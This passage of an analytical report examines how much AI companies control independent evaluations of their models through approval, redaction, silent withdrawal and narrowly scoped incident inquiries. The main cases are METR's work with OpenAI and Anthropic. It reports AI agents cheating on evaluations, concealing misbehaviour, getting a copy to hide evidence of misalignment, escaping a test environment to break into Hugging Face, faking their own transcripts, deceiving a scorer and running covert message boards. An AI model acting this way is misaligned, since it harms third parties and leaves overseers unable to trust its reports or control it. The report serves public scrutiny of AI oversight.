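Protection from bans also doesn't help people who can't afford to run tests. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, looking at who designed each one and who controlled its computing power, money and model access. Only two teams, Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa, controlled both the design and the resources, which the researchers rated as high independence. Three others were rated partially independent because they designed their own tests but relied on outsiders for the resources to run them, often free credits from AI or cloud companies. One of these, IrokoBench, had to combine computing power from five short-term sources.

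The study found a similar division in three joint tests by a network of government AI safety institutes. For one test, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the institutes leading the exercise ran them. Automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kiswahili was the language the Kenyan team knew best.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that some of this follows from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Money doesn't fully explain it either. Canada had no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises, and the records don't show whether it or Kenya wanted one. Still, Adan and colleagues' main recommendation to companies, renewable, multi-year access, would fix a real problem. A team whose free credits expire with the project can test one model,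 but it can't check whether the next version still makes the same mistakes in Kiswahili.

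## Publishing an evaluation: approval, redaction and withdrawal

An evaluator with excellent access may still be unable to tell the public what she found. Much of what she saw is confidential, so the company usually wants some control over her report. She has to agree on how much control it gets before she knows whether the results will be good or bad.

### What a company can do to a report

Suppose an evaluator tests how well a company monitors the AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that its staff use. She stages 50 incidents and writes in her draft that the monitoring caught 45. She adds that all five it missed involved agents able to change the company's training code, and that staff had known about this gap for two months.

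If the company can block the report, readers may never learn what it found, and they probably won't notice it is missing, because few people knew to expect it. A company that arranged three evaluations and blocked the worst report would leave the public with two that were accurate and favourable. A veto is also hard to justify as a way to protect secrets when the company can already remove any confidential fact.

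Redaction can mislead more subtly. If the company removes the second and third findings, readers see the true and favorable result that the monitoring caught 90% of incidents, but not that every incident it missed was somewhere a mistake could do serious damage. With a note about the missing text, they would know that something was removed, but not whether it was good or bad news.

A right of approval also lets the company bargain over wording. It might ask for milder wording, such as "caught most incidents, with some gaps in coverage", and an evaluator who wants to publish before the launch might agree. She might also write the milder version herself to avoid an argument. The company would then not have had to request a change, so even she might struggle to say how much the approval clause had changed her report.

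A company that receives a courtesy draft sees the text before publication but can't insist on changes. It can point out mistakes, which helps readers. It also gets time to fix a problem the report describes and announce the fix on the day of publication, so that the problem is already solved when people hear about it.

Finally, the company may be able to withdraw from the evaluation, which also removes its evidence. A report on the remaining companies can then misrepresent the industry even if it is accurate about each of them.

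### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.1

METR has published the terms of much of its work with AI companies, so its reports show how these powers work in practice.

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. It later described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, not the audit some people had taken it for. Everything was under NDA, and METR had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. METR also couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. A reader who knew only that outsiders had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities could easily have taken too much comfort from it.

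By August 2025, METR could publish a detailed report on GPT-5, though OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what the public version left out:

- details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI

Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

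In the checklist, METR asks the developer to confirm statements that METR can't test, such as that nobody trained the model to hide an ability. If the answers are vague or wrong, the test results may mean little.

In November 2025, under the same approval terms, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had assumed were true and had not verified. Most of the summary is informative, but OpenAI's response to one of METR's assumptions appears only as "confidential information related to our assumptions". METR had assumed that, for the next six months, the longest software tasks OpenAI's models could complete half the time would take a person less than 20 hours. Readers can't tell how strongly the confidential information supported that limit.

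### GPT-5.6 Sol

The June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the right to approve can matter even if the company never misuses it. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. Because of the cheating, METR's two main estimates of how long a task Sol could handle differed widely. A third estimate, which excluded the cheating attempts, was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

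METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research.

OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, which probably covered METR's reassuring conclusion, at least when METR wrote it. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that had since become public, but that information might not have been enough to support a warning. OpenAI had no reason to block the reassuring conclusion, so its publication doesn't show that OpenAI would have allowed an alarming one.

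Some evidence suggests that OpenAI used its approval power lightly. The post it approved describes Sol as cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It also mentions incidents inside OpenAI in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend. A company mainly protecting its image would presumably have removed these details. METR counted the incidents in OpenAI's favour because the company had caught them and told an outsider.

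METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", but it defended the arrangement. It argued that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders without having them passed on, and that it is reasonable for developers to check a report for secrets. METR also thought both sides could develop better methods more easily without a formal oversight relationship. These are good reasons to run the evaluation, but they don't give the public much more reason to rely on the result, and METR doesn't claim that they do.

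### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already obtained better terms for a different kind of project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

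METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very hard to stop. It expected that to change considerably within months.

No company had a right to approve METR's report. METR sent all four companies a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. A company could object to the overall finding but couldn't stop METR from publishing it.

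The companies had other kinds of influence, which METR describes in a footnote. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. Any company could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.

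METR depends on good working relationships with these companies, and it says this affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, which is a drawback for a customer or regulator who mostly wants to know which company is the worst.

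In some cases METR left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. A careful editor would probably do the same, but METR mentions doing this only for unflattering claims. If it held flattering claims to a lower standard, the report would be slightly more favorable to the companies than the evidence was, even though METR could defend every sentence.

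METR addressed these concerns in advance, saying it stood by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations". It called the project an excellent step but asked for clearer disclosure standards in future. The footnote makes METR's position more believable, because an evaluator trying to hide its compromises would be unlikely to publish a list of them, though METR could only list the ones it noticed.

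One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right about access, since METR can't study an internal model without the developer's help. But that may be changing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that the company has signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a public promise will make it more awkward for a company to drop its evaluator. METR has also taken on subjects that its partners might prefer it to avoid, including how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

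### A hypothetical example of silent exit

In a hypothetical assessment, 100 firms join and 20 of them have a serious safety problem. Ten of those 20 expect a poor result and withdraw, while the 80 firms without one all stay. The evaluator then reports on 90 firms, 10 of which have a serious problem. Readers see a rate of about 11%, although the rate among the firms that joined was 20%.

The evaluator examined every remaining firm thoroughly, and 11% is the right figure for them. If all 20 had left, she would have reported no serious problems.

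A real assessment covers far fewer firms, which makes the effect harder to spot. With five firms and the same odds, each has a 10% chance of both having a serious problem and withdrawing, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one firm does both. A reader who sees four firms named in the final report can't tell whether a fifth withdrew.

Announcing exits would help, but an exit doesn't prove that a firm has a serious problem. A firm may leave because its staff are busy or its lawyers are nervous. If eight of the 80 sound firms also left for such reasons, ten of the 18 firms that left, or 56%, would have a serious problem. That is much higher than the original 20%, so the public would be right to ask questions, but the other eight firms would be under suspicion despite having done nothing wrong.

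The best argument for letting firms withdraw quietly from an evaluation is that some would never join if leaving meant a scandal, and an evaluator learns nothing from a firm that stays away. A firm that joins and then leaves may at least fix something the evaluator pointed out. But the public doesn't learn what she saw, because she can't tell anyone.

An evaluator could compromise by publishing only the number of firms, such as "six firms began and five finished". In an industry this small, journalists might soon work out which firm had left, but readers would know that the sample had changed and could treat its average with more caution.

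### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR reviews them. METR can read text that Anthropic removes from the public version, so it can judge whether the removals were fair.

The arrangement began with a pilot report on the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both versions and asked METR to assess its redactions on four criteria:

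- Scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly.
- Balance: whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. The ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this material instead of removing it. The final version said that Anthropic had shared an estimate with METR, without giving the number, and included some details about the difference between the two Opus models.

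The review also led Anthropic to revise parts of the report over an issue that no outside reader could have found. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where people might see them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

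METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applied the same criteria to five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Its minor complaints were that Anthropic had removed one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside.

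Anthropic could redact METR's own text too, and could veto the whole review. METR rephrased one point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was doing the review, which made the veto less dangerous because people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

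Marked redactions are only part of what a company withholds. METR dropped one objection to the Opus 4.6 report after Anthropic privately explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. Readers learned that the explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was. METR didn't judge whether Anthropic should have published the information it sent privately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had no marked redactions to assess in a February 2026 report, but Anthropic had given METR some of the evidence in a separate non-public document.

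The Opus 4.6 report also contains an example of a true sentence that could mislead. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 staff members it surveyed believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of them had originally thought this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. The company had disclosed this in another public document. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured those five and thought the sentence somewhat overstated the result.

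METR has published its original reviews alongside the updated ones and advises readers to start with the original. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after seeing METR's objections, and the second review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Publishing both reviews is useful because someone who read only the second would have a better impression of Anthropic's first draft than it deserved.

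These reviews have been critical of Anthropic despite its control over them. In May 2026 METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

### The reviews of October and November 2026

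Anthropic's next report covered its models as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

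Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions. But Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR couldn't publish the examples, but it told readers that they gave reason to trust the monitoring less. This is much more useful than a note that some material is missing. It also matters to outside readers such as the blogger thezvi, whose positive reading in *Anthropic Risk Report* depended on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst. At least on monitoring, some of what Anthropic omitted was worse than what it published.

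The terms changed again for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much deeper access than before. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

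Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would probably help others do it. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell the two motives apart. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

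The main objection to this arrangement is that an evaluator's verdict is no substitute for the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Other experts who might interpret the redacted evidence differently can't see it.

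The same report shows how much a careful sentence can leave out. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also thought a true speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public sentence is equally consistent with a speed-up of 1.97 or 1.3, and many readers probably imagined something in between.

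METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so the missing precision mattered.

### Comparing the terms

| Work by METR | What the company could do | What it did, according to METR |
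|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, March 2023 | Keep all findings private under an NDA | METR called the work informal pilots and no audit |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Approve the post | Removed checklist details, reasoning extracts and some context |
| Review of Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication | Changed nothing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Approve the post | METR published OpenAI's assurances only in summary |
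| Review of the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Redact or veto | Had METR rephrase one minor point |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact its own information or leave silently, but not approve the report | Removed some supporting details |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve the post | Led to no change in conclusions or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Redact or veto | Redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after comments |
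| Research speed-up at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

METR's terms have improved since 2023, but not steadily. It published the Frontier Risk Report without needing anyone's approval, but a month later it needed OpenAI's approval for the Sol evaluation. The type of work may explain the difference, since the test of a single unreleased model and the report on four companies came under different agreements.

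The amount that a company removed is also a poor measure of how much power it had. Anthropic had the power to veto the October review but cut nothing from it, then removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment. The most likely explanation is that the October reviewers had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from, while the November team saw extensive private data and so had many more secrets to put in its draft. A heavily redacted report can be more informative than an unredacted one if its reviewers had much more access.

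### How to read a redaction statement

A redaction statement is a short note, usually near the top of a report, about what the company removed. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was "important to our conclusions". This assurance is useful, but it depends on METR's judgment of what was important and covers only the report's conclusions, which were about rogue deployments. It doesn't cover other questions readers might have, such as how the four companies compared.

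It also helps to check which document the statement covers. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic includes a statement that there were no redactions. This is true of the review, but Anthropic had left examples out of the public version of the report under review. Someone skimming the statement could easily miss this and assume that the company had hidden nothing.

If a report mentions no redactions, that is fairly good evidence that there were none when the evaluator's contract lets her disclose any that occur, but almost no evidence when the company can delete the disclosure too. A redaction statement can only appear in a published report, so it can't reveal that a company blocked publication or that an evaluator withdrew without saying so publicly. Readers have to look for those possibilities in the account of the contract terms.

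The most useful statements show whether the missing evidence would make readers more or less worried. An evaluator might write: "The company removed eight passages. Two made us more worried than the published evidence would, and the other six made no difference. The company could not block this report or edit this statement, and all five firms that began the assessment finished it." This reveals no secrets, so a company would struggle to object on grounds of confidentiality. If a report based on private access has no such statement, it is safest to assume that the company could have removed anything it wanted.

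## Investigating an incident inside the company: OpenAI and Hugging Face

An investigator who arrives after an incident has to reconstruct it from the company's records, which staff may still be collecting, whereas an evaluator who doubts a test result can usually run the test again.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't realise that its agents were responsible until about a week later.

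OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August and is unusually open about the terms of the inquiry. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the report could describe the inquiry's scope and main terms, so the company couldn't later remove that description as confidential.

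### The terms

On 28 July, the day before the two sides reached an agreement, METR published the questions it thought such an investigation should answer, and The Decoder reported METR's call for independent inquiries into root causes. The agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

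The seven questions that METR and Redwood could answer were:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

Six of these resemble questions on METR's list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is a fair question. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the test's targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and METR found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But because training was out of scope, the report could examine how another group's test had contributed to the incident but not how OpenAI's training had. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain why they took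 assignments from one another, but the investigators had no mandate to pursue it.

OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the software store the agents used, on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. These dates are sensible for explaining one break-in, but they exclude May, when agents began leaving each other messages, and 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems. In practice, almost every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

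Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood conducted the investigation. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back for two more two-day visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

As usual, METR took no payment, but its free use of OpenAI's models was worth about $400,000. This is a weaker financial tie than a fee because METR could use this free access only for the investigation, but it still made the work depend on OpenAI's cooperation. The investigators could initially process 40 million tokens a minute, and OpenAI had raised that limit tenfold by the last visit.

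About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said it had also locked its own researchers out of the model, which was a reasonable precaution because the model had just broken into another company. But without access, the investigators couldn't test whether the model would attack again under slightly different instructions.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked where they weren't sure what an agent had meant. They left out one passage because a paraphrase would have sounded more certain than they were, whereas readers could have judged the original wording for themselves.

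The company also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Readers can't see a change of emphasis the way they can see a marked redaction.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. To get through all the transcripts in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 a day, or one every seven minutes of an eight-hour day.

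Nobody could read all the transcripts in full, since many ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take one person more than six working days to read at 250 words a minute. About 1,000 of the transcripts were available only for the last two days, which left each person about 170 to read per day.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says it spot-checked this work as much as it could but had to defer to the AI "to a substantial extent". METR found several errors late. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

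The AI also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, but the AI's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first AI might have been too harsh.

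GPT-5.6 Sol was also a doubtful choice for reading the transcripts because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught a lie. Using another company's model for part of the work would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators have good evidence that they saw most of what the agents did, because they could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their transcripts. Their account of the basic sequence of the break-in is also fairly reliable, because Hugging Face published an account from its own systems.

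Percentages describing the agents' goals are much less reliable. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Readers can safely conclude that such interest was common, but neither number is reliable.

The extra visits greatly changed the findings. On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, received about 200 more, and got the full set of messages late on the last day. Their first draft said they couldn't draw confident conclusions. They asked for broader data on 3 August, but told OpenAI they could go ahead without it if the report explained what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because assembling all the data would have taken much longer.

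During the second visit, the investigators tested how much of the relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, they could find the author of only three in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a nearly complete set and invited the investigators back.

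The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had succeeded in faking parts of their own transcripts, and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have been based on less than half of the evidence, missed the serious finding about faked transcripts, and misidentified one of the leading agents as a project stage.

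OpenAI deserves credit for giving the investigators extra time, but they still had too little. Even at one hour per transcript, three people would have needed about 11 weeks to review them all.

### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI also published its own technical report on 26 August. It is 37 pages long, and the report by METR and Redwood is 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

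The two reports don't independently confirm each other. OpenAI read and commented on several drafts of the investigators' report and used their work in its own report. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

| Subject | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| How the agents reasoned and organised themselves | In depth | In outline |
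| Warning signs in May and June | Almost entirely out of scope | Yes |
| The attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Out of scope | Yes |
| OpenAI's response and its plans | Out of scope | Yes |
| How training contributed | Out of scope | In part |
| The agents' exact instructions | A summary | No |
| Agents' use of a German wiki in May | No | No |

Some of the most embarrassing facts appear only in OpenAI's report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using such a board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity knocked out the Artifactory server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The events that led to the break-in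 began on 8 July.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It was good of the company to publish this, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to ask whether staff should have stopped the test in June, or why news of the message board didn't reach the leaders responsible for incidents. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI describes it as an expert retained to assist its lawyers, and companies often keep such work confidential.

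METR and Redwood, the investigators, told Forlini that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers to it as legitimately obtained. They said the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task. This corrected the public account of the agents' motive. The Decoder had reported in the summer that the agents attacked to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI's report also says they inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions.

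That is a more worrying motive, because it means the agents were trying to deceive whatever was checking them. The evidence is decent but not conclusive. An AI reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to inspect those classifications closely, and note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

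Neither report prints the instructions that OpenAI gave the agents. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report left them out, and got no reply when she asked about it. METR and Redwood had a question about the instructions and answered it with a short summary, writing that the agents were to use only one specified weakness and would fail if they did anything else. Readers can't check whether some other phrase in the instructions encouraged the agents to persist no matter what.

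The more serious omission became public nine days later, on 4 September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki for programmers and used it to share ways of cheating on tasks. According to The Next Web, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd discovered the activity. They had no access to OpenAI's systems and had searched the open web for signs of unauthorised agents.

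The inquiry did not cover the wiki activity because it happened in May, outside the inquiry's dates. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and confirmed it only after Reuters published its story. Fortune (2026) soon reported traces of the agents' activity on more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

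METR noted in a footnote to its report that several researchers had described a general tendency among these models, since at least May, to set up unauthorised message boards. But the agreement barred the investigators from asking whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. Outsiders used public web pages to answer part of that question within two weeks.

### Was the inquiry too narrow, or not independent?

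The New York Times headlined its report on the inquiry "After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash". The AI Now Institute reproduces a passage in which its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021, compares AI companies with the nuclear and aircraft industries. She argues that those industries also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders still get access to their systems. "I think that it can be done for A.I. providers," she said.

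Official investigators of air accidents have legal powers that METR lacks, so her comparison is an argument for a law. She is right that trade secrets needn't prevent access. OpenAI showed the investigators more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and cited intellectual property mainly as a reason to limit what they published. Intellectual property also doesn't seem to explain the narrow scope, because an outsider could judge OpenAI's response to the June alert without revealing anything about how it trains models.

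There is a good case that the inquiry should not be called independent. OpenAI set the dates, supplied every record, selected the first transcripts and could cut text from the report. It also decides whom to invite after the next incident. METR admits, as it did for the Frontier Risk Report, that its relationships with companies influenced its drafting and editing. This time the investigators also worried that their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders.

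On the other hand, METR took no fee, and it twice told OpenAI that its data was inadequate and got more each time. It also published a long list of reasons to doubt its own findings, which a company hoping to be cleared is unlikely to have wanted. METR's analysis seems independent, but OpenAI controlled too much of the rest of the inquiry for the whole to be called independent.

METR responds to such criticism by saying that bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable and that the exercise sets "an excellent precedent". OpenAI's staff were still working out what had happened when the investigators arrived, and made time to answer their questions. An investigator who insisted on ideal terms might have spent August negotiating while staff forgot details.

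But a precedent can also lower expectations. Another company could offer two days and seven questions after its own incident, and answer complaints by quoting METR's praise. Whether this precedent improves matters depends on what companies agree to next.

The evidence from OpenAI's later conduct is mixed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. The 29 July agreement had excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from its scope, so this access was a real improvement. But OpenAI dismissed its contact for METR the same month.

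### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic also had four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, after a configuration mistake left the models connected to the internet. It disclosed three of them on 30 July and the fourth in September, when it announced that METR would investigate all four.

| | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
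| Time | Two days, later six | Eight weeks, extendable if both agree |
| Records | Almost all from 7 to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the incident period |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed | Employees may share confidential information |
| Size of the incident | About 1,200 agents working together | Seven test runs, with each agent working alone |

Anthropic's terms look much better, and the job is far smaller. METR will study seven runs and have about nine times as long as it had at OpenAI, although the wider set of transcripts could add a lot of reading. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. Anthropic's summary of the agreement doesn't cover redaction or approval, the terms that will determine how much the public learns.

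The arrangement was useful even before METR started, because a company that has to hand over its records has a strong reason to search them properly first. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to give METR, it came across the set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

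Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed the internet was a simulation. By September it had altered the evidence in the transcripts and rerun its models from various points. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public site, still took harmful actions when Anthropic made it clearer that the site was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

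Anthropic had full access to its own models and still got the explanation wrong in its first account, which it says it rushed to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a good reason to treat any quick inquiry as provisional, including the one at OpenAI, where the investigators couldn't rerun the main model. Anthropic has also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can test its interpretation. OpenAI's limit of thirty excerpts allows very little such checking.

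METR has published several related pieces since August, including written testimony to the US Senate in September about the Hugging Face incident and the wider risks from agents. As of 23 November, METR had not listed a report on Anthropic's incidents among its publications. An eight-week agreement signed in September would have ended by about then unless extended. The delay isn't suspicious yet, since the OpenAI report took more than three weeks of drafts, comments and further visits after only two days of initial work.

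## Placing assessors inside a company and letting staff speak to them

Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to METR and Redwood about the Hugging Face incident, and one of them mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The transcripts might never have revealed this, because they recorded only what the agents did during the incident. Employees also know which records exist, which warnings their managers received and which safeguards a busy team has switched off. An embedded assessor will learn much less from employees who are afraid to talk to her.

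### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign when he left that spring, said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

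Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained similar provisions and his signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI said it was removing the clauses from its exit paperwork. It also released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

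OpenAI apparently never enforced the clause, but it probably didn't need to. A former employee with most of her savings at stake had good reason to stay quiet, and a reporter or evaluator would not have known she had something to say. The reversal let former staff criticise the company, though they still could not disclose its confidential information.

### The dismissals of October 2026

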